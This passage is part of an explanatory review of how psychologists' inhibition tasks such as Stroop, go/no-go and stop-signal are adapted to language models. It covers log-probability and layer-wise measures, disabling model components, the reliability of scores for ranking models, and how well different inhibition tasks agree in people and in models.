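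Zhang and colleagues make a reasonable general case for log-probabilities, which have a clear statistical meaning, are available through an ordinary paid service without access to a model's internal activity, and can differ between conditions even when accuracy is perfect. They also found much the same pattern at temperature 1. They acknowledge that they tested one model and relied on correlations, and suggest manipulating the log-probabilities in future work. The objection is only to averaging log-probabilities over a whole reply.

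#### The comparison with brain activity

Zhang and colleagues also looked for correlations between the 39 people's brain activity and GPT-4o's log-probabilities. They found some for the n-back and letter-number switching tasks, but none for stopping. They suggest that GPT-4o may handle stopping in a fundamentally different way from people.

The lack of a correlation is weak evidence for that. With 39 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant, before any correction for testing many brain regions. All 39 runs also came from the same model, so it is unclear why one run of GPT-4o should resemble one particular person. That makes the correlations on the other two tasks hard to interpret as well.

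### A go/no-go comparison without the wording problem

To find out whether no-go trials cause conflict, a tester could replace the two sentences with single letters. In half the conversations, K means "press" and M means "do not press", and in the other half the meanings are reversed. The prompt leaves out the human role, the calculation time and the name of the task. The tester then measures the log-odds of the correct letter over the wrong one.

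The tester also needs to vary the proportion of go trials, because the original 50:50 split did little to bias GPT-4o towards pressing. As in the go/no-go tests described earlier, the tester fills in a history of correct responses and then presents one new item. The table shows invented log-odds for a model that tends to repeat the more common response.

| Go trials in the history | New go item | New no-go item |
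|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 6.7 |

The correct letter is at least 60 times as likely as the wrong one in every cell, so accuracy would be perfect at temperature 0. The log-odds still show that a run of go trials makes withholding harder. If they dropped by the same amount after every history, that would instead suggest that the no-go rule itself is harder.

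Running the original sentences alongside the letters would show how much of the published difference came from wording. In Chinese, both sentences start with the words for "I choose" and then continue with "press" or "not". Comparing the probabilities of "press" and "not" at that point would measure the decision without the words that follow.

### Following the cued answer through the layers

Log-probabilities at the output show how likely the wrong answer was relative to the correct one, but not whether it was the more likely of the two at an earlier layer. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can estimate this with the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last.

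Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied it to 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. One task asked for the capitals of countries and American states. For Illinois the correct answer is Springfield, but Chicago is the larger and better-known city. They calculated the log-odds of the correct answer over the tempting one at every layer and derived two measures:

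- **Change of mind** is the largest lead that the tempting answer loses by the final layer.
- **Time to decision** is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

If the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago at five layers are 0.5, −2, −1, 1.5 and 4, the change of mind is 2 and the time to decision is layer 4. Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind did not follow this pattern for logic problems or for sentences that went against gender stereotypes. On the questions about capitals, a mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, typically favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one later. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and the largest Llama model the correct one.

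Layer-by-layer measures are the closest substitutes for reaction time so far. They improved predictions of people's response times, typing corrections and mouse movements on the same items over the models' final probabilities alone. But the time to decision is a depth in the network rather than a duration, since the model always goes through all its layers. Hu and colleagues also did not instruct the models to withhold a response. Chicago is just a wrong answer, so the results show competition between answers and not control by an instruction.

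Rana supplied the missing instruction by banning the expected word in prompts such as "The capital of France is ___". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the banned word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. It then rose steeply for the words the model most expected, whether or not the model went on to obey the ban. The probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to an average of 0.22 by the end when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it disobeyed. The rise and fall both happened in the last quarter of the network.

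Log-odds from early layers can also be misleading because the probabilities are near zero. If a layer gives "Paris" a probability of one in a million and "London" one in ten million, the log-odds favour Paris by 2.3, although the layer predicts neither word.

To test what carries the ban's effect, Rana copied activity from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. When the model had obeyed the ban, copying the activity after the last layer raised the banned word's probability by 0.38. That result is guaranteed because this activity completely determines the next token, so the earlier layers are more informative. Copying after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, but copying after layer 24 or 25 raised it by 0.07 at most. Apparently, the last two layers could still use information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt.

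Rana also measured how much the parts of each layer added to the banned word's raw score. For the most expected words, attention in the last layer lowered the score by 1.2 when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it disobeyed. The feed-forward network, which processes the information at one position, raised the score by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it disobeyed. Obedience therefore went with attention lowering the score slightly more and the feed-forward network raising it much less, which "suppression" describes only loosely.

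### Disabling components

A stronger test of suppression is to disable a component and see whether the cued answer returns. Early work of this kind looked for components that rule out wrong answers in ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied "negative heads" in GPT-2 Small, which are attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. A copy-suppression head lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. This isn't yet inhibition, because a text Stroop prompt contains both "red" and "blue", and the head could lower the score of either one regardless of the instruction.

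*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined GPT-2 Medium on questions about the colours of listed objects, which it answered correctly 49.6 percent of the time. Forcing three "inhibition heads" and one negative head to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7 percent. Later heads then paid less attention to those colours and were more likely to copy the right one. GPT-2 Medium therefore had components that could rule out wrong answers, but the researchers had to direct their attention to those answers. *Talking Heads* (2024) separated similar heads into components. When only one component of each head was kept, a score for how strongly the heads steered the model away from a competing name fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

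According to *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) and two other groups looked for competing mechanisms and found attention heads that promote either a memorised answer or the one given in the prompt. Such competition doesn't require a mechanism that suppresses the losing answer.

Mann and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time in prompts that banned a word. By their count, about 30 percent of heads suppressed the banned word, 27 percent made it more likely, and the rest had little effect. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers around layers 12 to 17. 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80 percent of the ban's backfiring. But without prompts that mention the word only in passing, we can't tell from these results whether a head responds to the ban or just to the word.

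The most direct use so far of a Stroop task on models with disabled components is a control condition in a study of logic. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) searched the internal activity of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B for the smallest part sufficient to judge whether an argument is valid. At a middle layer, this part spanned only two of 4,096 dimensions in Qwen and one of 3,840 in Gemma. Removing it reduced accuracy on the logic task from 99 percent to about 51 percent, roughly chance, but left performance on a text version of the Stroop task largely unaffected. Keeping only that part preserved accuracy on the logic task but ruined performance on the Stroop task.

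The Stroop task therefore doesn't depend on this part of the models' mechanism for logic. The study didn't look for a component that suppresses the printed word, and its Stroop prompt stated the ink colour in words, which makes the task easy. The models' failure when only one or two dimensions remained is also unsurprising, because they lost most other abilities too.

Anyone who does look for such a component should repeat a positive result with different answer labels. Most of the study's tasks used the labels 1 and 2. Removing the logic-related activity from the last layer tested in Qwen reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions to zero with those labels, but did no harm when the labels were A and B. That activity was controlling which label Qwen wrote, so removing it in a Stroop test could look like releasing the cued answer.

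Disabling one head at a time can also miss an effect. *Copy Suppression* describes backup heads, which take over a head's behaviour when researchers disable it. If the model still withholds the cued answer after one head is disabled, that head may have been suppressing the answer before.

### What could show suppression

To tell whether an instruction weakened one answer or strengthened a competing one, we need to compare both with unrelated answers. For the word RED in blue ink, these could be "green" and "yellow". The table gives invented raw scores for two models that behave identically.

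| | "Red" | "Blue" | Reference words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, asked to describe the picture in one word | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Model D, asked for the ink colour | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model E, asked for the ink colour | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Models D and E both score "blue" one point above "red" when asked for the ink colour. In model D, the lead of "red" over the reference words has dropped from 5 points to 1, while in model E that lead is unchanged and "blue" has risen. The difference between two words in log-probability equals their difference in raw score, so a tester can make this comparison without access to the model's internal activity. Both prompts should call for a colour word, or the instruction may also shift the reference words' scores.

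Even model D may not contain anything that acts against "red". The parts of the network that support "red" may just contribute less, as the feed-forward networks did when Rana's model obeyed. A case for active suppression would need a component that passes four tests:

- It lowers the score of "red" when the instruction is to name the ink.
- Disabling it brings "red" back on incongruent items.
- Disabling it does not stop the model from naming the colour of a row of Xs.
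- It has little effect on "red" when the instruction is to read the word.

The third test rules out damage to colour naming in general, and the fourth rules out a head that suppresses repeated words regardless of the goal. If disabling a component instead lowers "blue" and leaves "red" unchanged, the component strengthens the goal.

Models that work from images could also fail because the word may be much easier to detect than the ink colour, before any instruction applies. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* tested CLIP, which matches images to captions and does not follow instructions. When the word and ink colour conflicted, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8 percent of the time and for the ink colour about 20 percent of the time. When scrambled letters replaced the colour words, it chose the right ink colour about 78 percent of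 the time. In CLIP's internal representation of an image, words were more clearly separated than ink colours, and editing the word shifted its choices far more reliably than editing the colour.

If a chat model's representation of the item comes from an encoder like this, the word may have an advantage before the instruction has any effect. Researchers could check by training a simple classifier to read the ink colour from the model's activity on trials where it answers with the word. If the classifier fails, the model had little colour information for the instruction to strengthen. If it succeeds, the colour information reached the model, but the model still answered with the word.

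Once researchers have found a component that passes the four tests, they can also disable it during a go/no-go task. If false alarms rise and answers on go trials stay accurate, the two tasks share part of a mechanism.

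## Making scores reliable enough to rank models

People who test language models often want to rank them by how well they hold back a habitual answer. Such a ranking depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from stable differences between the people or models tested rather than from noise. In people, inhibition tasks often produce unreliable scores, even though some of their effects are among the easiest in psychology to replicate.

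### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave Stroop, flanker, go/no-go and stop-signal tasks to 50 undergraduates in one study and 62 in another. Nearly all of them came back about three weeks later and did everything again. Each session had 720 Stroop trials, 720 flanker trials and 600 trials of each of the other two tasks. Hedge and colleagues then calculated how consistently each score ranked the students:

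reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance between sessions covers changes that affect everyone, such as getting faster with practice, while error variance covers fluctuations that differ from person to person.

| Score | Reliability, first study | Reliability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra time on incongruent trials | 0.60 | 0.66 |
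| Flanker: extra time on incongruent trials | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Go/no-go: commission errors | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stop-signal: SSRT, integration method | 0.36 | 0.49 |

By convention, a reliability of 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent. The estimates are rough, and the 95 percent interval for the first Stroop figure runs from 0.31 to 0.78. But the students could be measured consistently, since their answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.89. Reliability also doesn't show what a stable score measures. Part of SSRT, for example, reflects sensory and motor delays.

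The averages showed all the expected effects. Every attempt to replicate the Stroop effect succeeded in Many Labs 3, a project that repeated the same experiments in many laboratories. Similarity between people explains both the robust effects and the poor rankings, a combination that Hedge and colleagues call a paradox. When nearly everyone shows an effect to a similar degree, the effect is easy to replicate, but there is little difference between people to rank them by.

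Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, compare the true differences between people with the noise from trial to trial. Suppose the average Stroop effect is 60 milliseconds and nobody is truly faster on incongruent trials. If people's true effects follow a bell curve, their standard deviation can't be much more than 25 milliseconds, or some would fall below zero. By contrast, one person's response times within a single condition typically vary by about 200 milliseconds from trial to trial. In data from 24 tasks, this trial noise was typically about eight times as large as the true differences between people.

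If s is the standard deviation of people's true effects, σ the trial noise and L the number of trials per condition, then

reliability = s² / (s² + 2σ²/L)

The noise term is doubled because the effect is a difference between two averages, each with its own noise. With s = 25, σ = 200 and L = 100, reliability is 625/(625 + 800) = 0.44. Raising reliability to 0.80 takes 512 trials per condition.

The same 100 trials are more than enough to show that the effect exists. The observed effects would have a standard deviation of √1,425, or about 38 milliseconds, so with 50 people the average would have a standard error of 5.3 milliseconds. An average effect of 60 milliseconds is 11 times that.

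### What subtraction does to reliability

Most interference scores are differences between two conditions, and a difference is often much less reliable than either of its parts. Suppose the scores in both conditions have the same variance, V. Their reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, with a mean of r, and the correlation between the two conditions is c. If the noise in one condition is independent of the noise in the other, the correlation comes entirely from people's true scores. Then

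variance of the observed difference = V + V − 2cV = 2V(1 − c)

variance of the true difference = r₁V + r₂V − 2cV = 2V(r − c)

Dividing the second by the first gives

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If scores in the two conditions have a mean reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50. If the correlation is 0.85, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.33. Subtraction removes what the two conditions share, mainly how fast a person is in general, but keeps the noise from both.

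Difference scores can be less reliable in real data than in the example. In *Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language*, response times had reliabilities of 0.96 on congruent Stroop trials and 0.94 on incongruent ones, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.46. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for the separate conditions but 0.02 to 0.25 for differences and similar scores.

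Differences in accuracy can be more reliable than differences in response time. In the studies by Hedge and colleagues, students made few errors on congruent flanker trials, so subtracting those errors changed the score little. The flanker error score had reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.72, higher than those of the score based on time. Subtraction also changes little for language models that are nearly perfect on congruent trials, so their rankings are unreliable only if the models also differ little on incongruent trials.

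### How far the remedies have helped

The most dependable way to make scores more reliable is to run more trials. The Beckman Institute's *Beckman researchers advance individual measures of inhibitory control to improve assessment precision* (2025) describes a study in which nine people did inhibition tasks over 36 sessions. The researchers estimated that a precise individual score takes about 1,000 trials, or roughly an hour of testing. The suggested number for a widely used flanker test from the US National Institutes of Health is 40. Adding participants does not make up for having too few trials. Rouder and colleagues point out that a study with many people and few trials produces "high confidence in a greatly biased estimate" of how strongly two tasks are related.

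Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021), in *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, criticise a rule of thumb of about 100 trials per condition and recommend choosing the number by simulating the planned experiment. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people over several days and concluded that measuring a stable trait may take more than one session.

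#### Statistical models of trial noise

Hierarchical models are designed to separate noise from true differences between people. They represent each response time as the sum of a person's usual speed, that person's own Stroop effect if the trial is incongruent, and trial noise. They also assume that people's true effects follow a bell curve. Fitting these parts together gives an estimate of how much of the spread in scores comes from true differences. It also moves extreme scores towards the group average, because an extreme score is likely to be partly luck.

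Rouder and Haaf showed that hierarchical models improve the retest reliability of response-time differences, according to *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* (Molloy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *A Tutorial on Using Generative Models to Advance Psychological Science* (Haines, Kvam and colleagues, 2025) reports the same improvement from three hierarchical models applied to the data from Hedge and colleagues.

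| Data | Usual retest correlation | Range across three hierarchical models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, first study | 0.50 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Stroop, second study | 0.63 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Flanker, first study | 0.32 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Flanker, second study | −0.13 | 0.64 to 0.74 |

The usual figures differ from those Hedge and colleagues published because Haines and colleagues kept every trial and participant and used a different correlation. The improvement is large, but the estimates are very uncertain. For the first Stroop study, one model's 95 percent interval runs from 0.46 to 1.00.

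The higher figures estimate how well people's *true* effects agree across sessions, not how well the scores from one session rank people. If everyone completes the same number of equally noisy trials, the simplest hierarchical model moves every score towards the average by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. Such a model can show that stable differences probably exist, but it can't recover information about an individual that isn't in the trial data.

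Rouder and colleagues concluded that hierarchical models don't solve the problem, contrary to their hopes. They simulated 200 people doing two tasks with 100 trials per condition and a true correlation of 0.2 between the tasks. The hierarchical estimates of that correlation ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. They think the main advantage of these models is showing how uncertain the estimate is.

Recent results are mixed. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* found that reliability was poor with traditional methods and much better with hierarchical models. But *Comparing the reliability of individual differences for various measurement models* (Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic statistical models and models based on psychological theory on four Stroop datasets, and they improved reliability in only one. Molloy and colleagues combined a hierarchical model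 with a detailed model of how people decide. The conflict-specific parts of their model had typical retest correlations of 0.11 to 0.48, which they consider too low for good studies of individual differences.

#### Tasks without a difference score

In *A Toolbox Approach to Improving the Measurement of Attention Control*, Draheim, Tsukahara and colleagues blame difference scores, especially in response times, for most of the weak and conflicting results about individuals, and favour tasks that don't need such scores. *The Impact of Math Attitudes and Gender in Future School Choice* used children's versions of the Stroop, flanker and Simon tasks (in a Simon task, the position of a stimulus conflicts with the response). Much as in the squared tasks, the answer options could conflict too. The score was the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, and its reliability was 0.94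 to 0.96. These figures measure how well the items within the test agree, so they aren't comparable with reliability on a retest after three weeks.

A score without a baseline also reflects general speed and skill. These are stable and differ a lot between people, so they may account for some of the score's reliability. Hedge and colleagues warn that researchers who drop the baseline may get stronger correlations without learning more about control.

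Researchers can also keep the conflict but make people differ more in how they handle it. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* added a manipulation that encourages people to process the conflicting information. Over five experiments, a flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task produced reliable scores in under 100 trials each. This is probably the most promising remedy for language models, because testers can change the difficulty of a prompt with almost no effort.

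### What counts as a subject

In a human Stroop test, each person is one subject. With language models, the tester has to decide whether a subject is a model, a version of a model, a prompt or a single run. The right choice depends on what the tester wants to rank.

In a ranking of models, each subject is one model in one fixed configuration, including its exact version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and tools. If a company updates a model but keeps its name, the updated version is a new subject. Two versions of one model can both appear in the ranking, but they aren't independent evidence about models in general, because they share much of their training. *CogBattery* therefore grouped its 54 models into 23 families. To estimate uncertainty, it drew whole families at random 5,000 times, so that a family with many members couldn't make a result look more general than it was.

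A prompt counts as a subject only if the tester wants to rank prompts, for instance to find the system prompt that best stops an assistant from making needless tool calls. When the aim is to rank models, differences between equally good prompts are a source of error.

Runs of one model that differ only in their sampling seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws, should almost never be treated as separate subjects. They are samples of the same model's behaviour, much like repeated trials from one person. The 120 simulated participants that Zhang and colleagues compared with 1,970 adults were 120 runs of GPT-4o, all with the same underlying tendency to be misled by the printed word. The true variance between them was therefore zero, and so was their reliability as separate subjects, however much their scores differed. Assigning each run a different persona could create stable differences,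 but these would be differences between prompts.

Counting runs as participants also makes results look too precise. Suppose a model always gets the same 45 of 50 Stroop items right and the other 5 wrong. After 120 runs the tester has 6,000 answers, 90 percent of them correct. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But the answers cover only 50 items. If these are a sample of all the items that could have been used, the standard error is 4.2 points, no matter how many times the same items are run.

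### What counts as a retest

People who retake a test after three weeks come back in a different mood, with more practice and only a vague memory of the items. A language model with the same weights doesn't change in these ways, so waiting three weeks makes no difference unless the company alters the model or the software. The tester therefore has to choose what to vary between the two tests.

| What the retest changes | What poor agreement between the two rankings suggests |
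|---|---|
| Only the random draws, with the same prompts | Too few samples at this temperature |
| The items, such as new words and colours | The ranking depends on which items the tester happened to choose |
| The wording of the instruction | The ranking depends on how each model reads one phrasing |
| The answer labels, such as swapping A and B | Some models prefer a label whatever it means |
| The date, for a model run by a company | The company may have changed the model or its settings |

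Any claim that goes beyond the original list of items requires testing on new items. A claim about inhibition equally requires testing with new wordings and labels, because a model's ability to hold back a habitual answer shouldn't depend on whether the instruction is "name the ink" or "report the colour of the letters".

Rerunning the same prompts at temperature 0 is the weakest form of retest. If the software is fully deterministic, the second run repeats the first, and the two rankings agree perfectly. Even a model that answers "red" to every item would be perfectly consistent by this measure. If model A gets 18 of 20 items right and model B gets 17, they will get the same scores on every rerun, but a different set of 20 items could easily reverse their order. The remaining noise comes from the choice of items rather than from random sampling of responses.

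*CogBattery* shows that a repeatable score may not measure what it is supposed to. When the researchers reran 51 models at temperature 0 with the same software and weights, the responses matched on more than 95 percent of steps. The rerun included a task in which models bet a low or high amount on their answers by choosing the letter A or B. When the researchers swapped which letter stood for which amount, 30 of the 51 models still chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, and only seven usually switched letters to keep the same amount. Repeating the task without the swap would have made most of these models seem to prefer a particular bet, when they mainly preferred a letter.

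Comparing odd and even trials within a single session can overstate reliability. Hedge and colleagues found that SSRT had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.89 by this method, far above the retest figures. They suspect that this is partly because the staircase bases each delay on the one before. Long Stroop lists could cause a similar problem. A model that starts reading the words halfway through a 40-word list will score about the same on the odd and even words, but it may switch at a different point in the next list. The two halves of a split should therefore come from separate lists or conversations.

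### When the paradox returns

Strong models can all be so accurate that the noise is larger than the differences between them. Suppose a group of models gets about 97 percent right on both congruent and incongruent trials, with 100 trials of each, and their true interference varies across models with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

Each answer is either right or wrong, so the noise follows from the accuracy. A proportion p measured over L trials has an error variance of p(1 − p)/L. Here that is 0.97 × 0.03/100 = 0.000291, or 2.91 in squared percentage points. Interference is the difference between two such proportions, so its error variance is 5.82. The true variance is 1² = 1, and

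reliability = 1 / (1 + 5.82) = 0.15

To reach a reliability of 0.80, the error variance has to fall to 0.25, which takes 582/0.25 = 2,328 trials per condition. Rouder and colleagues use the same formula for response times, but trial noise here is 17 times as large as the true differences, compared with about 8 times in typical human data.

Testers can rank models reliably with fewer items if they give every model the same ones, because an item that is hard for all the models then lowers all their scores instead of adding noise to the ranking. Log-probabilities may also separate two models that both answer correctly, though testers need to check the reliability of this measure too.

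Making the task harder can help far more. Suppose a stronger habit lowers average accuracy on incongruent trials to 80 percent and raises the standard deviation of the models' true interference to 8 points. The error variance rises to (291 + 1,600)/100 = 18.9, but the true variance rises to 64, so reliability with the original 100 trials is 64/82.9 = 0.77. The harder items still have to test the same thing, so the tester needs the neutral and balanced controls described in earlier sections.

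Extra trials can't reduce every kind of error. Suppose each wording of the instruction shifts each model's interference by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With a single wording, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, however many trials are run, because the shift is the same on every trial and never averages out. Spreading the trials over four wordings cuts the variance from wording to 0.25 and raises the maximum reliability to 0.80.

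If no model makes any errors, more trials of the same kind are unlikely to help at all.

### Why an unequal panel looks reliable

A test's reliability depends on who takes it. Hedge and colleagues note that the same test will look more reliable in a more varied population, unless the noise grows as well. A panel of language models can vary more than the people who take part in psychology experiments, because it can include one model that barely follows instructions and another that almost never errs.

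Suppose half the models in a panel are strong, with true interference of about 1 percentage point, and half are weak, with about 40, and the standard deviation within each half is 1 point. All the models get 97 percent of congruent trials right, and each condition has 100 trials. The gap between the halves makes the true variance about 381, while the average error variance is only about 17. Reliability is therefore 0.96 for the whole panel, but only 0.13 among the strong models and 0.04 among the weak ones. The test can separate strong models from weak ones almost perfectly but can hardly rank the models within either half.

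*CogBattery* reports high reliability estimates from a panel like this, with models ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Its Stroop and flanker estimates are for overall accuracy rather than interference. The high estimates therefore don't show that the same items could rank five leading models. A developer choosing between those five should look for a reliability figure calculated from models of similar strength.

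### Choosing the number of trials and reporting uncertainty

1. Decide which models the ranking is for and fix each one's configuration. If the aim is to compare leading models, leave weaker ones out of the reliability calculation.

2. Run a pilot with about 100 items per condition on as many of these models as possible, using at least two wordings and swapped labels. Use new items rather than repeated runs of a few items.

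3. Estimate the true spread by subtracting the error variance from the observed variance of the interference scores. For example, suppose 12 models with 97 percent accuracy in both conditions have an observed variance of 9.6 squared points. The error variance is 5.8, which leaves 3.8 for true differences and gives a reliability of 3.8/9.6 = 0.40.

4. Calculate the trials needed. For a target reliability R, true variance s² in squared percentage points, and accuracy p in both conditions,

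   L = 20,000 × p(1 − p) × R / [(1 − R) × s²]

In the example, reaching a target of 0.80 takes about 610 trials per condition. But with only 12 models, the pilot results would also be consistent with no true differences between models, so it is wise to plan for a smaller spread. If the true variance were half as large, the test would need about 1,200 trials per condition.

5. Simulate the full design before running it, as Schubert and colleagues recommend. The formula assumes independent answers, so the simulation should include whatever breaks that assumption, such as long lists, shared conversations or differences between wordings. If the required number is too high, make the items harder and repeat the pilot.

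6. Split the final test into two versions with different items, wordings and labels. Correlate the models' interference scores on the two versions. This gives the reliability of a test half as long, and the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts a correlation r into an estimate for the full length. A correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.75.

7. Report each model's accuracy in both conditions and its interference with a 95 percent interval. To get the interval, draw the items at random with replacement many times and recalculate the score each time. If several items share a list or conversation, draw whole lists or conversations. With 100 trials per condition and 97 percent accuracy, the interval is about 4.7 points either side of the score.

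8. Use the same draws for all the models and report how often each one comes first. "Model A ranked first in 58 percent of draws" is more informative than a table that simply puts it at the top. For a claim about language models in general, draw whole families of models as well.

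## Comparing tasks with each other and with behaviour in use

Even if a Stroop test ranks models reliably, a go/no-go test may rank them differently, and the Stroop scores may not predict which models will obey an everyday prohibition, such as "summarise this report without naming the company". Anyone who wants to treat a score as a measure of general inhibition needs evidence that it agrees with scores on other inhibition tasks and predicts behaviour in use. Psychologists have compared inhibition tasks in people for decades, and scores on different tasks correlate much less than they would if the tasks measured the same ability.

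### Agreement between tasks in people

In *Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake and colleagues (2000) gave 137 students nine tasks meant to measure three abilities: shifting between tasks, updating memory and inhibition. The inhibition tasks were a Stroop task, a stop-signal task and an antisaccade task, in which a square flashes on one side of the screen and an arrow then appears on the other side for 150 milliseconds. People tend to look at the square, which makes them likely to miss the arrow.

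Miyake and colleagues found that scores on their three inhibition tasks correlated at only 0.18 to 0.20. They still found evidence of an inhibition factor, which they estimated from what the three scores had in common. A statistical model with separate factors for shifting, updating and inhibition fitted the data better than one with a single factor. The three factors correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.63.

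A factor like this explains little about any one task. In a factor model, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, which are the tasks' correlations with the factor. Loadings of about 0.46 for the antisaccade task, 0.41 for the stop-signal task and 0.44 for the Stroop task reproduce the three correlations. The factor therefore explains 21, 17 and 19 percent (the squared loadings) of the differences between students on these tasks. The antisaccade score also correlated slightly more strongly with two of the updating tasks (0.22 and 0.26) than with the other inhibition tasks.

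Friedman and Miyake (2004) gave nine inhibition tasks to 220 adults, and scores on different tasks correlated at 0.23 or less. The antisaccade, stop-signal and Stroop tasks again formed a factor for withholding a habitual response, while the flanker task and two others formed a factor for ignoring distractors. The two factors correlated at 0.67, and the data could not rule out that they were a single ability. Neither was related to a third factor, for resisting confusion from previously memorised words (correlations of −0.04 and 0.05). Even this fairly favourable study therefore found that inhibition tasks measure at least two unrelated abilities.

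Later results were less favourable. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, re-analysed factor studies with 46 samples and 9,756 people. The original studies had supported anything from a single factor to models with no separate inhibition factor. In the re-analysis, the most frequently accepted models differed between age groups.

Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) compared younger and older adults on inhibition tasks with good reliability, but scores on different tasks correlated only weakly. They identified one factor for withholding habitual responses and another for ignoring distractors, but this two-factor model explained little of the variation. Older adults did worse on the first factor and better on the second, which is hard to explain with a single ability that declines with age.

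*How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*, a recent review by Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues, describes how attempts to find an inhibition factor have gone wrong. In some studies, the inhibition scores did not form a factor. In others, they formed one only together with scores from other kinds of task, or the factor mostly reflected one or two tasks.

Some pairs of tasks correlate more strongly than others. In Hedge and colleagues' data, stop-signal reaction time shared 27 percent of its variance with go/no-go commission errors (a correlation of about 0.52), but less than 2 percent with the Stroop and flanker scores. This pattern fits the distinction between response inhibition and interference control better than it fits a single ability behind all four tasks.

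### Noise or no single ability

Psychologists disagree about why the correlations are so weak. One view is that people do have a general inhibition ability, but noisy scores hide it. Noise in one task is unrelated to noise in another, so it pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

Miyake and colleagues reported reliabilities of 0.77 for the antisaccade task, 0.92 for the stop-signal task and 0.72 for the Stroop task. Correcting for these reliabilities raises the correlations between the tasks only from 0.18–0.20 to 0.22–0.27. However, the reliabilities come from comparing two halves of a single session, which can make scores look more stable than they are. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, closer to what Hedge and colleagues found for Stroop and stop-signal scores over three weeks, an observed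 correlation of 0.18 would imply a true correlation of 0.37.

The other view is that the tasks do not share a single ability. Each one also requires people to recognise colours or shapes, choose a key and decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, and people differ in all of these. Oberauer points out that a general ability would require some people to favour goal-relevant information over distractions more strongly than others do, across different situations and goals.

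Research on task switching supports this second view. Rey-Mermet and colleagues report a median reliability of 0.82 for the usual switching score, which is also a difference between two conditions. Scores from different switching tasks correlate substantially and form a single factor. The same methods can therefore find a shared ability where there is one, even when they use difference scores.

Noise probably explains part of the weak agreement between inhibition tasks, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because some reliable tasks also failed to agree. Either way, someone testing models has reason to measure how well two inhibition tasks agree before using one in place of the other.

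### How models and people compare in CogBattery

*CogBattery* tested 54 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The human results came from earlier studies, most of which published each participant's data.

The Stroop prompt gave the ink colour as a label, and the model had to name that colour and ignore the word. The flanker version used text arrows, and the go/no-go version used colour words. For these three tasks, the models completed trial sequences that human participants had seen. All the models answered at temperature 0, and all but three answered without reasoning first.

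*CogBattery* also reported results for models that passed a minimum standard, or gate, on each task. For the Stroop and flanker tasks, a model had to beat chance on congruent trials. For go/no-go, it had to press reliably more often on go trials than on no-go trials. The table gives average results, with the number of models that passed each gate in brackets.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Models that passed the gate | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
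|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 39.9 points (51) | 9.4 points |
| Flanker: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 37.8 points (18) | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: false alarms | 21.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% (45) | 0% |

The difference between models and people is clearest on the Stroop task. Conflict lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points more in models than in people (95 percent interval 25 to 45 points), and excluding weak models did not reduce the gap.

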